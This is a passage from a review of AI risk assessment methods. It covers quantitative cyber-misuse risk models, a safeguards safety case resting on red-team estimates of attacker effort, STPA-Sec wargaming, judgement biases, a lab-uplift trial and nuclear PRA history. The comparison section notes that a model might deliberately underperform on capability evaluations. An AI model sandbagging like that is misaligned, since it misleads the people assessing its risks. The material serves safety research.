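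An assessor can take failure modes, dependencies and claimed probabilities from a safety case and use them in a pathway. The risk estimates can in turn support or challenge the safety case's claims, and the search for hazards can show which scenarios the safety case has to address. If tests show that a model lacks a skill that a pathway requires, the assessor can give that pathway a very low probability, and the developer can cite the estimate in an inability argument.

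This exchange could become circular. Suppose the fictional developer claims in its safety case that monitoring stops 80% of criminals. An assessor uses the 80% to calculate a low risk, and the developer then cites that low risk in the safety case as evidence that the release is safe, even though the calculation added no evidence for the 80%. Recording the source of every estimate, as the workbook requires, makes this mistake easier to spot.

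Experts from established risk fields reviewed drafts of the framework. They particularly liked breaking scenarios into steps, writing down the uncertainties and working from both ends of a pathway. They asked for exercises to calibrate assessors before they begin and for more detailed guidance on threat modelling. Their approval is some evidence that the procedure is sensible, but it is not evidence that two teams would give the same model the same risk level, or that the level would be correct. When the paper appeared, the workbook was an early version undergoing its first user tests, and case studies on AI systems were still planned.

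Wisakanto and colleagues admit that people are bad at telling small probabilities apart, that the workbook's examples may limit what assessors imagine, and that the results may not be perfectly reproducible. A deep assessment can also take too long for an urgent decision. Wisakanto and colleagues accept less precision in return for breadth, and think the framework is most valuable when combined with safety cases, scenario planning and red teaming.

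### SaferAI's models of cyberattacks

Researchers at SaferAI, which also produced the work of Touzet and colleagues, want estimates exact enough for events to prove them wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of being 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion if a model passes a certain benchmark score, and sets out six steps for producing such claims. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) then applies the method to nine kinds of attack.

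The team began by choosing scenarios from 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack type. It kept those that were realistic, common in the past and likely to become worse with AI, and dropped near-duplicates. The nine that remained range from deceptive messages sent by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Two pairs of scenarios have similar attackers and methods but differ in the size of the target, to test whether AI helps attackers succeed against better-defended victims.

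In the second step, the team builds a model of each scenario from four factors:

expected yearly loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues divide the probability that an attack succeeds into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what attackers do into 14 "tactics", such as gaining initial access. In the model, an attack succeeds only if every stage does. They see a trade-off, because smaller stages are easier to match with a test but may leave out routes that an expert would include in a single overall judgement.

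Third, they estimate each factor for a world where AI gives attackers no significant help. They use crime statistics, case studies and security companies' reports, mostly from before criminals widely used AI. One expert reviews each model. To check that reviewers were paying attention, the team secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities it sent to one reviewer, along with the reasons for those three. He objected to all of them. The test is clever and more than most such projects attempt, but it involved one person and doesn't show how small an error he would have noticed.

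The fourth step is to choose measurements of AI capability. The team used two benchmarks with 40 tasks each: Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses real software flaws. They called red-team results and uplift studies the most comprehensive options, but decided that these cost too much and go out of date with each new model.

Fifth, experts estimate how the factors depend on benchmark performance. For each of about five tasks of increasing difficulty, they imagine an AI model that can reliably solve that task but nothing harder, and estimate what each factor would be if attackers had full access to the model. They make their estimates individually, discuss them and then revise them. Sixth, a Bayesian network combines the factors, and a Monte Carlo simulation turns the experts' ranges into a range for the loss.

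### From a benchmark to a loss

In one of the nine scenarios, a criminal group steals a small company's data, locks its files and demands money. The numbers here are invented to show how the calculation works.

Suppose the experts think an attempt would succeed 6% of the time with an AI model whose hardest task took the fastest human team 30 minutes, and 8% of the time if the task took 90 minutes. A new model's hardest task took people 60 minutes. Halfway between the two estimates is 7%. The experts' answers for the other factors give the rest of the table:

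| Factor | Without AI | With the new model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal groups | 100 | 110 |
| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 26 |
| Probability that an attempt succeeds | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Damage per success | $500,000 | $550,000 |
| Expected yearly loss | $50 million | $110 million |

No factor rises by more than 40%, but the loss more than doubles. A developer that looked only at the success rate would miss much of the increase.

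Each estimate comes with a range. For quantities such as the number of attempts, Murray and colleagues fit a curve whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. If the curve for attempts runs from 15 to 60 with a peak at 26, its average is about 30. The average is higher than the peak because the number of attempts could exceed the best guess by much more than it could fall short. Using 30 instead of 26 raises the estimated loss to about $127 million.

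In each draw, the simulation takes all the factors from one expert. Suppose one expert thinks AI would multiply each of the four factors by 1.2 and another thinks it would double them. The first expects the loss to roughly double and the second expects it to rise 16-fold, so the average increase is about ninefold. Mixing the two experts' answers within a single draw would reduce the average increase to 6.6-fold and produce many intermediate results that neither expert believes.

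In the real study, Murray and colleagues found that AI available at the time increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios. The estimates were significantly higher still for a future AI that could solve every task in the benchmarks. No single factor explained most of the increase, and AI didn't consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The team advises against using the exact figures for decisions. The study's "current" AI also dates from 2025, when the best models solved about 60% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. Later models are more capable.

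The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. They also disagreed more when the benchmark task was harder. The estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable AI, which is where a developer would most want them.

Only one of the nine models used a panel of human experts, which had nine members. A panel needs up to a month of part-time work from people who know both AI and cybersecurity. For the other eight models, the team used a language model to simulate five experts, much as Barrett and colleagues did, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The simulated estimates of probabilities were close to the human ones, but the simulated estimates of increases in quantities were often smaller, which lowered the estimate of total risk.

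The simulated experts were also more certain than the human experts, especially about highly capable AI. A developer that replaced its human panel with the simulated one would get a lower estimate with a narrower range, and the narrower range could make the estimate look more reliable. Murray and colleagues report that the simulated estimates stayed within 3.6 percentage points of each other when the team switched between the two benchmarks, but as with Barrett and colleagues' panel, this is evidence of consistency rather than accuracy.

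The model's ranges describe uncertainty about average losses, not how much individual losses vary, so Murray and colleagues think the ranges probably understate the risk from rare, enormous attacks. The model also leaves out the possibility that higher success rates would attract more criminals. In the example, if the rise from 5% to 7% brought in another 40 groups, the expected loss would be $150 million instead of $110 million.

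Murray and colleagues list comparison with real outcomes as future work. They hope to publish predictions before others run uplift studies, and to look for the predicted changes in security companies' data. For example, one of their risk models predicts a large increase in this kind of ransomware attack per criminal group once AI can solve all of BountyBench. It is hard to tie a change in the number of attacks to a particular level of AI capability, because AI keeps improving while the attacks are changing. But if a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and damage stays flat, they would take that as strong evidence against the model.

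### A safety case for safeguards against misuse

Benchmarks measure what a model can do without its safeguards. A developer that relies on refusals, filters and account bans also needs to know how much these reduce the danger. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* summarises an example safety case that the institute wrote with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT for a hypothetical developer in this position.

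The argument starts with red teamers estimating how much effort a malicious user would need to get past the safeguards. Testing all the safeguards together is often impractical, so the developer evaluates them separately and combines the results into an estimate of how much they slow attackers down.

That delay goes into an "uplift model", which estimates how far the obstacles discourage real misuse. The model also uses tests of dangerous capabilities, to estimate how much the AI would help without safeguards, and a threat analysis, to identify who might want that help. It combines these inputs to estimate the remaining risk. If the estimate is below a limit set in advance, it supports the claim that the release is acceptably safe.

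Suppose 100 amateurs a year would use the fictional developer's model for break-ins if it had no safeguards, and one in ten would succeed only because of the model. That makes ten extra break-ins a year. The developer believes that 60 of the 100 would persist if the safeguards added a day of work, but only 20 would persist if they added a week. If the red team estimates that they add a week, the expected number of extra break-ins falls to two, which is below the developer's limit of three, so the claim holds.

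The AI Security Institute expects new ways around the safeguards to appear after release, so the developer keeps measuring the risk, for example by paying outsiders to report weaknesses. If a discovery in the fictional case cut the delay from a week to a day, extra break-ins would rise from two a year to six, double the limit of three. If the developer restored the week's delay within three months, the year's total would be at most 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3. The safety argument therefore depends on how quickly the developer repairs the safeguards as well as on how strong they are.

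This is a better use of red teaming than a list of successes and failures, because a developer can compare the effort an attack takes with the effort attackers are likely to make. It also avoids relying on a run of failed attempts. But the conclusion depends on how many people give up after a day or a week, which nobody can observe directly. If 40 amateurs instead of 20 would persist for a week, there are four extra break-ins and the claim fails, even though the red-team result is the same. One person may also find a method and share it, so that the others face almost no delay.

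The institute presents the case as one possible argument. A developer might instead argue that its model is too weak to help with misuse, or that society has become better protected, for instance because operators have strengthened critical infrastructure. The example shows that the steps connect, but it provides no prediction to compare with real misuse because the developer is hypothetical.

### Wargaming the whole system

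A red team can spend weeks testing an AI model and learn little about the product around it, such as which machines the model controls or who reads its alerts. In *Operationalizing Wargaming for STPA-SEC of AI-Enabled Systems*, Walsh, Schulker and Cunningham (2026) report that earlier research at their organisation, Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, found this weakness in red teaming of generative AI. That research also found that testers often failed to connect their attacks to real-world harm.

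Their alternative builds on STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), a hazard analysis method from Leveson's work at MIT. STPA-Sec is its security version. Analysts first list the losses they must prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands to each part of the system and what information comes back. Next, they look for unsafe control actions, including failures to act. Finally, they work out which attacks could cause those actions. The same design flaw can allow both an accident and an attack, so one repair may prevent both.

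Walsh and colleagues had both sides of a wargame use this analysis on a group of drones guarding the edge of a military base. An AI agent let one person supervise all the drones. The defenders, or blue team, knew the design and chose protections for it. The attackers, or red team, had limited knowledge of the design, so they worked out the responsibilities any such system would have, such as planning a route and remembering what to report. The real design included all five responsibilities they identified.

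The teams listed the same four losses, but the blue team put loss of life first and the red team put loss of sensitive information first. They also found mostly the same hazards, though the blue team missed the possibility that a drone could become uncontrollable. This is a small example of how a second team can find a hazard that the first missed, even when both use the same method.

The red team proposed 21 attacks:

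| Question | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Was the attack relevant to the system? | 20 yes, 1 no |
| Had the blue team anticipated it? | 10 yes, 11 no |
| Would it succeed? | 3 yes, 7 partly, 11 no |

Walsh and colleagues conclude that STPA-Sec helps red teams aim at serious losses and look beyond the AI model. This is plausible because attackers can use the control diagram to look for weaknesses in the sensors, the flight controls or the human supervisor too. They also conclude that STPA-Sec enables defenders to anticipate attacks, but the evidence for this is mixed. The blue team missed more than half of the attacks, and no other blue team tried the same task with an ordinary security checklist for comparison.

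The totals don't show whether the blue team had missed most of the ten attacks that at least partly succeeded. If it had, better anticipation would probably improve security, but if it had foreseen most of them, its problem was finding protections that work. Walsh and colleagues also don't state who scored the attacks. The outcomes seem to be judgements about a described system, since in one case the result was that only practical red teaming could settle the matter. The exercise's most practical benefit may be separating attacks the team can judge on paper from those that need a real test, because real tests are expensive.

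### Where the four constructions differ

| Construction | What it joins | Where expert judgement matters most | Checks in the published work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PRA for AI | PRA with findings from red teams, benchmarks and safety cases | Choosing hazards and deciding how much each finding says about a step | Experts' feedback on the design |
| SaferAI's nine models | PRA with capability evaluations and expert elicitation | Translating a benchmark task into numbers of attacks, success rates and damage | Falsified estimates sent to one reviewer; comparisons of simulated and human experts |
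| Safeguards safety case | A safety case with red teaming, capability evaluations and a risk model | Estimating how many attackers a delay would discourage | A worked argument for a hypothetical developer |
| STPA-Sec wargame | Hazard analysis with red teaming | Deciding whether an attack would work | One exercise with 21 attacks |

None of the four assessments had been validated against real outcomes when published, but some would be easier to test than others. Researchers could build the drone system and try the attacks. They could compare the red team's estimate of a week's work with how long it takes the real offenders the developer catches. SaferAI's models predict yearly numbers of common crimes, so a few years of data might expose a large error. PRA for AI is the hardest to test because many of its scenarios are rare or have never happened, but two teams could independently assess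 the same model to at least show whether the risk levels are reproducible.

Scenario planning plays little part in any of the four assessments. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios favour familiar kinds of attack, but consider this reasonable because they look only 12 months ahead. The safeguards argument also depends on outside events, since criminals could use the rival's downloadable model to avoid the fictional developer's safeguards.

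Three of the assessments also depend on capability evaluations, so they can fail together. If testers don't bring out everything a model can do, or the model deliberately underperforms, PRA for AI gives the pathways too low a likelihood, SaferAI's models start from too low a benchmark score, and the safeguards case understates the help a determined attacker would get. Murray and colleagues expect that the chance of such an underestimate would matter more than any other parameter in their own models if they included it. The wargame avoids this problem because its teams start from the losses and the control structure, but it doesn't produce a probability that could correct the other three.

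## Studies of how people judge risk with one method or several

In all four assessments, somebody had to choose which dangers to list and what probability to assign to each step. Psychologists have studied both kinds of judgement since the 1970s, usually with students and on topics far from AI. A second method could correct some of the errors they found and make others worse.

### Branches missing from a fault tree

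In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked college students and experienced garage mechanics to evaluate tree diagrams of a familiar problem, a car that fails to start. Each tree had four to eight branches, including a catch-all for other problems.

Removing branches from such a tree should make people raise their estimate for the catch-all branch, because the missing causes still produce failures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people with the complete tree blame the battery for 25% of failures, the ignition for 20% and "other" for 5%. If somebody deletes the battery and ignition branches, "other" should rise to 50%. If people raise it only to 15%, they have assigned the remaining 35 points to the branches they can still see. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people were insensitive to what was missing, and that the mechanics made the same mistake as the students.

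This is a problem for Kaplan and Garrick's "other" category, because people tend to assign it too little probability, and for anyone who reviews a finished risk model. The fictional developer's tree had no branch for theft of the model, and an expert reading that tree is in much the same position as the mechanics. There is little reason to expect AI experts to do better than the mechanics, who had seen many cars fail. Asking the reviewer to list dangers before seeing the tree might help, but this experiment didn't test that.

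### Detail makes an event seem more likely

In the same study, people gave a cause more weight when it appeared as two branches instead of one. Tversky and Koehler built a general account of this effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, rather than to the events themselves. Each description has some "support", s, which is how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is then

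P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Someone might be asked how likely it is that a person died of natural causes. If "natural causes" has a support of 6 and "unnatural causes" has 4, the answer is 6/10, or 60%. Changing "natural causes" to "heart disease, cancer or other natural causes" keeps the meaning the same but brings more evidence to mind. If support rises to 9, the answer becomes 9/13, or 69%. Listing types of unnatural death instead would push the answer below 60%. The theory also predicts that two complementary probabilities will add up to 100%, but that the total will exceed 100% when people judge three or more possibilities separately. Tversky and Koehler's experiments supported these predictions.

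People might take the examples as a hint from the experimenter. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked each participant to estimate the percentage of couples whose number of children matched the last digit of the participant's own phone number. The experimenter did not choose the digit, so it could not be a hint, but the estimates for the different digits still added up to more than 100%.

The effect depends on which examples people see. Other psychologists later found that listing examples did not generally raise estimates, and that examples untypical of the category lowered them. So people might judge "serious harm from AI" less likely after reading a list of exotic AI disasters than after reading the phrase alone. Tversky and Koehler also found that judgements of frequency were less inflated than judgements of probability. The fictional developer might get better answers by asking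 how many of 1,000 similar companies would suffer a break-in than by asking for the probability at one company.

Philip Tetlock saw the same problem when he put political experts through scenario exercises. One, around the time of a referendum on Quebec's independence, was about whether Canada would break up. According to Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, the experts' probabilities for the basic question added up to 1, as they should. When Tetlock divided the possibilities into detailed combinations of election results, referendum results, economic downturns and levels of acrimony, the probabilities added up to 1.58 on average.

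Tetlock had sorted his experts into "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea to everything, and "foxes", who draw on many small ones. Foxes usually forecast better, but in the exercises their totals rose to 2.09. Another account of the exercises (Econlib, 2006) adds that foxes who specialised in the country concerned were the most prone to the error. The exercises, which also covered the Japanese economy, led people to raise their probabilities for events that never happened.

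An obvious repair is to scale the numbers so that they add up to 1 again. Here is how that might work for one expert, with invented figures that have Tetlock's average total:

| Outcome | Before the scenarios | After the scenarios | After scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canada stays together | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Quebec leaves | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| Canada breaks into several parts | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
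| Total | 1.00 | 1.58 | 1.00 |

The total is correct again, but the expert now thinks Canada is almost as likely to break up as to survive. Scaling doesn't undo the effect of the exercise, because the stories inflated the probabilities of some outcomes more than others. Collins reports that after scaling, the foxes' accuracy fell to the level of the hedgehogs'.

Risk tables lack even this check. The three probabilities in the fictional developer's table add up to 0.0111. If a vivid discussion of supplier attacks had made one of them ten times too high, the total would still be far below 1, so nobody would notice the error. Dark speculation separates its writers from its underwriters to avoid this inflation, but the underwriters still read a detailed story, so the separation probably removes only part of the effect.

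Scenario work doesn't have to make forecasts worse. In *Better forecasting*, Collins describes a tournament whose organisers trained participants in either probabilistic reasoning or scenario development for less than an hour a year. They told the scenario group to examine their assumptions, identify the drivers of change and consider best and worst cases, but also to make their probabilities add up to 100%. Collins calls the training a rare exception to the generally weak evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions. Tournament forecasters also receive scores, which Tetlock's experts could ignore and most AI risk assessors never get.

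### Scenario planning and better decisions

A method that makes probability estimates worse could still improve decisions. In *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, Meissner and Wulf (2013) studied 252 graduate management students to see how scenario planning affected decision quality and framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. A manager with this bias might approve a release on hearing that monitoring stops 80% of criminals, but refuse it on hearing that one in five gets through. Scenario planning reduced the bias and had a more positive effect on decision quality than traditional planning tools did.

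The result on framing is the stronger of the two. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) point out in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* that the other result relies on the students' ratings of their own decisions. People who have just spent time on an elaborate exercise may well feel that they decided better.

Phadnis and colleagues found only two other experiments in the literature on whether scenarios change managers' judgement, and their results conflicted. In one, business students gave wider ranges for quantities such as profit margins after using scenarios, which suggests lower confidence. In the other, psychology students became more confident in their long-range forecasts of social trends than a control group did. All three experiments used students.

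So Phadnis and colleagues ran workshops for people who actually make such decisions, including transport executives and government planners. American transport agencies wanted advice on which roads, railways and ports to invest in for the next 30 years. Each expert gave recommendations before the workshop, worked through one scenario, and then heard how the investments fared in the others. Two workshops yielded comparisons of the experts' judgements before and after they had considered several scenarios:

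| | State transport department | Ocean port |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investments judged | 16 | 15 |
| Pairs of judgements, before and after | 343 | 285 |
| Pairs in which the advice or the confidence changed | 55.1% | 69.5% |
| Confidence before | 46% of judgements "highly certain" | 0.811 on average |
| Confidence after | 46% of judgements "highly certain" | 0.814 on average |

Most judgements changed, but overall confidence stayed the same. In the first workshop, recommendations against an investment rose from 69 to 94. After using several scenarios, experts also preferred more flexible ways of making certain investments.

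The agencies needed everyone's advice, so there was no control group, and some of these changes would have happened anyway because people rarely answer the same question identically twice. The port's questionnaire had finer levels of confidence, so it would have recorded smaller changes, which may explain its higher figure. After Phadnis and colleagues randomly assigned experts to scenarios within each type of employer, the experts became more favourable to investments that were useful in their own scenario and less favourable to those that weren't, a pattern that chance explains poorly.

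That result is also a warning about using a single scenario. If the fictional developer's staff spend a day on the future in which programmers automate break-ins, they will probably want to spend money on that danger afterwards. It also isn't possible to tell from the workshops whether any of the changes were improvements, because the roads and ports have to serve for decades.

The laboratory study in *Overcoming strategic persistence* had participants play several rounds of a business simulation in which they had to change strategy to succeed. Analysing multiple scenarios made them more willing to abandon a failing strategy because it helped them believe in a new one, but the benefit depended on how well they had done before. An AI developer faces a similar choice when its safeguards stop working. None of this later work repeats Meissner and Wulf's test of framing, so their main finding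 rests on one experiment with students.

### Estimating the parts or the whole

Probabilistic risk assessment assumes that experts do better when they estimate small steps and somebody else combines the answers. In 2026 a critic questioned this assumption in an exchange with SaferAI's researchers about their models of cyberattacks. He guessed that cybersecurity experts would predict the yearly damage more accurately if someone simply described the AI system to them and asked for a total.

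The researchers replied that experts in their workshops had found narrow questions easier to think about, and that the answers to such questions were easier to combine. They also pointed to three studies from between 1988 and 1996, which a standard textbook cites as evidence that people estimate better when they break a question into parts. They conceded that the studies were old and might not apply to AI, and that multiplying the partial estimates together in a model could cancel any gain in accuracy.

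A small calculation shows how that could happen. Suppose an expert who estimates the yearly loss directly is typically wrong by a factor of 5. The alternative is to estimate the four factors in SaferAI's models, each typically wrong by only a factor of 2. The error in the product depends on whether the four errors tend to go in the same direction:

| Correlation between the four errors | Typical error in the product |
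| --- | --- |
| 0 | Factor of 4 |
| 0.12 | Factor of 5 |
| 0.5 | Factor of 9 |
| 1 | Factor of 16 |

If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and estimating the parts is slightly more accurate than estimating the whole. A correlation of only 0.12 between the errors removes this advantage. Higher correlations are plausible, since an expert who overrates AI will probably overrate its effect on all four quantities.

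The critic's more fundamental objection was that the models leave out how people would respond to attacks. Profitable attacks would attract more criminals, defenders would spend more after heavy losses, and governments might intervene. In his view, experts can account for these effects in one overall estimate but not in answers to narrow questions. SaferAI's researchers agreed that the models' biggest drawback was probably that they are static, but doubted that overall estimates would handle these effects better.

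The critic argued that if experts accept the same narrow facts but still differ about the total risk, they must disagree about how to combine those facts, and that using only their narrow answers hides this disagreement inside a model the organisers chose. The researchers replied that people who give different totals may be picturing different attacks, since experts interpreted even very narrow questions in different ways, and that a shared model keeps them considering the same attacks.

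Both points can be true, and the researchers accepted that averaging over different interpretations might even be an advantage, though they hadn't tested this. They hope to collect both overall and detailed estimates and use the first to check the second, but estimating one scenario with human experts cost them $10,000 and took eight weeks.

Even if overall estimates prove more accurate, a developer still needs estimates of the parts to choose between safeguards. It could ask for an overall estimate separately and investigate any large gap between that and the total calculated from the parts.

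### From benchmark tasks to experts' estimates

SaferAI's researchers had already tried a small version of their method. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked how test results should change the estimate for one step of one attack. In the scenario, a criminal group uses targeted deceptive emails to gain access to the systems of a large American company in the S&P 500. The step is whether the group then succeeds in creating and installing malicious software.

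The team invited 20 experts in cybersecurity and AI to a two-hour online workshop, and seven answered every question. Professional forecasters had earlier put the criminals' chance of success without AI at 25%, which the experts received as a starting point. For each of five tasks from Cybench, the benchmark of hacking puzzles, the experts then estimated the criminals' chance of success if that task was the hardest their AI model could solve. The fastest human team had needed 7 minutes for the easiest task and 330 minutes for the hardest.

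The workshop followed the IDEA protocol ("investigate", "discuss", "estimate" and "aggregate"). Experts spent seven and a half minutes reading about a task and writing down an estimate with reasons. They then discussed one another's estimates for five minutes, to clear up ambiguities and share evidence, and had two and a half minutes to revise their own. They did not have to agree, and the organisers averaged the revised estimates.

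| AI available to the criminals | Estimated chance of success |
| --- | --- |
| None | 25% |
| Models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1 | 30–35% |
| A model that solves all of Cybench | 40–65% |

The models in the middle row are long out of date. The experts' answers also differed widely, and the team excluded those of two people who had misunderstood the question. Such misunderstandings are one reason to let experts talk before they settle on a number, but some remained here even though the experts had talked and faced only one narrow question.

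A more serious limit is the lack of a comparison group. Nobody estimated the same probability without seeing the benchmark tasks, or without the 25% starting point. The rising estimates show that experts respond to test results in a sensible direction, but not that the results made the estimates more accurate, and no one has observed the true success rate.

The experts also assumed that the criminals could use all of the model's capabilities. Murray and colleagues treat the chance of getting that access as a separate probability, which a red team's findings about safeguards would help estimate. Suppose a model raises the criminals' chance of success from 25% to 50%, but its safeguards keep out four groups in five. The groups kept out still have a 25% chance, so the overall chance is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 25% = 30%. If a red team finds a trick that lets half of all groups in, the overall chance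 rises to 37.5%.

For their later, larger models, Murray and colleagues spread the two rounds of estimates over a longer period and had experts work at different times. A model can have tens of quantities, each estimated for five levels of AI capability, so 30 quantities would need 150 estimates in each round. At the workshop's pace of 15 minutes per estimate, one round would take more than 37 hours.

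### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Researchers can check experts' estimates of how much AI would help a beginner by measuring the effect. Chatbots already outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they would also help people with almost no laboratory experience carry out laboratory skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence.

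Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 people, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models had no safety classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous requests. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone in a real laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The assessors who judged success didn't know which group each participant was in.

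The main measure was whether people completed three tasks in the middle of the process: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

This result does not prove that AI gives no help, because with so few successes the trial would more likely than not have missed even a doubling of the completion rate. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without it, a difference that just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the procedures, with higher completion at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. In a statistical model that pooled all the tasks, the estimated increase in success was about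 1.4-fold, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose that analysis after seeing the low completion rates, which makes it weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

For a risk assessor, the range is more useful than the finding of "no significant difference". If a pathway had a 1% chance of success without AI, the trial's range would put the chance with AI between about 0.7% and 2.6%. A serious increase is therefore possible, but an expert's guess of a tenfold increase would be hard to reconcile with the trial. The range applies to novices using models from mid-2025, and newer models may help more. It also covers only laboratory work, and an attack would require much more than that.

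Participants in the trial also misjudged AI. Between the second week and the eighth, those without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with it came to think it was helping less. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource. The models often produced wrong DNA sequences, and a novice had little chance of spotting the errors. Biosecurity experts know far more than these participants, but they too have to imagine how much an AI model would help, and a model's high test score may lead them to overestimate it.

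### No direct comparison

No published study appears to have assessed the same AI system with both a single method and a combination, then checked which assessment was better. The closest evidence is indirect. Psychologists have tested habits of judgement one at a time. Some of the AI studies combine two kinds of evidence without a comparison group, and the others, like the laboratory trial, measure one quantity that a combined assessment would need.

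Researchers could compare using one method with using both by planting 20 weaknesses in a copy of an AI product and recruiting 30 teams with similar experience. Each team would have 40 hours. Ten teams would spend them on a risk assessment, ten would spend them on red teaming, and ten would divide them between the two. The hours should be equal because a team that did both jobs in full would have twice as long to find weaknesses. Each team would also estimate how often each weakness would let an attacker succeed, and the researchers could score those estimates by running the attacks.

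Red teams would have an advantage if all 20 weaknesses were faults in the model's answers, and risk assessors would have one if many were gaps in procedure, such as an alert that nobody reads at weekends. A fair test would include both kinds and have people outside the competing teams choose them.

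## The record of nuclear power, aviation, finance and defence

Nobody has run such a trial, but some older industries have used several of these methods side by side for decades and have had accidents to learn from. Nuclear power has the longest and best-documented record.

### The Reactor Safety Study

American regulators at first relied on deterministic safety analysis, in which engineers check that a plant survives fixed severe conditions, whatever their probability. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, explains that designers listed "credible" starting events, such as loss of outside power, and had to show that the plant could cope with each one. They could ignore a meteor strike, which was considered possible but not credible.

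Early attempts to calculate the probability of a reactor accident went badly. In 1953, General Electric tried to do so for the plutonium reactors at Hanford, but concluded within eight months that it couldn't get realistic figures, partly because none of its statisticians or engineers understood both the reactors and the statistics. In the mid-1960s, a contractor estimated the yearly chance of a catastrophic accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶. At the lower figure, a reactor would run for an average of about 700,000 times the age of the universe between accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission, which promoted and regulated nuclear power, decided not to rely on these numbers.

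In 1972 the commission recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor at MIT, to lead a larger study. It took three years and $3 million, according to *The Reactor Safety Study* by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and more than 50 people worked on it. They modelled two plants with event trees and fault trees. The newly created NRC published the result in 1975 as WASH-1400, the first full PRA of nuclear reactors. The accompanying press release claimed that someone living near a plant had a one in five billion chance per year of dying in a reactor accident.

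Critics attacked the calculations, and the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. In 1978 the group reported that it couldn't tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty. Data were scarce, and the study team had no good way to quantify common-cause failures, such as two pumps breaking down because the same crew maintained both wrongly. The study also dealt poorly with earthquakes, fires and human error. Lewis told the NRC that the executive summary was really a public statement that reactors were safe. Leveson's complaint about safety cases, that people who set out to show a system is safe will tend to succeed, evidently applies to risk assessments too.

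In its response, the NRC (1979) withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer regarded the overall risk estimate as reliable. But it praised the method and supported wider use of it, within limits. Staff could use the study's probabilities to compare designs or requirements, but not as the main basis for a regulatory decision, and they could not estimate absolute failure rates without adequate data. In 2025, Barrett and colleagues came to a similar view of confidence in AI safety cases.

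### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks after that statement, on 28 March 1979, pumps failed in a cooling system at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, and so did the backup pumps. Pressure rose in the reactor, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open, although the control panel indicated that it was closed. Coolant kept escaping, the operators misread their instruments and shut down pumps they needed, and part of the core melted.

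WASH-1400 had anticipated this type of accident. Until then, engineers had concentrated on large breaks in the coolant pipes, where the pressure drops and automatic low-pressure pumps can flood the core. After a small break, the pressure stays high, so the plant needs different pumps and depends more on its operators. The study found that small breaks and human error contributed much more to the risk of a meltdown than people had thought.

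The study did not predict the actual sequence of events. According to Bartel, its model did not include operators switching off pumps they needed because they misread a meter, and the pressurised-water reactor that the team analysed came from a different manufacturer. The study did correctly predict that the containment building would hold most of the radioactive material. Its incomplete list of scenarios was therefore still useful, and would have been more useful if the NRC had acted on it sooner. An inquiry led by the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin criticised the agency for being slow to apply such methods.

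The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Perspective on NRC's PRA Policy Statement* (2006) lists the main steps by which PRA then spread. In 1988 the NRC asked every plant to look for its own weaknesses and strongly encouraged the use of PRA. In 1995 it adopted a policy of using PRA more widely, to complement deterministic analysis. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* warns that PRA's success has come to look inevitable, even though engineers had spent decades failing to calculate accident probabilities.

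### How accurate were the probabilities?

In 1990 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published probabilistic risk assessments of five American nuclear plants. The assessments put the chance of a core melt between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 per plant per year. A few years earlier, the commission had admitted that nobody could validate such figures directly because there was too little data.

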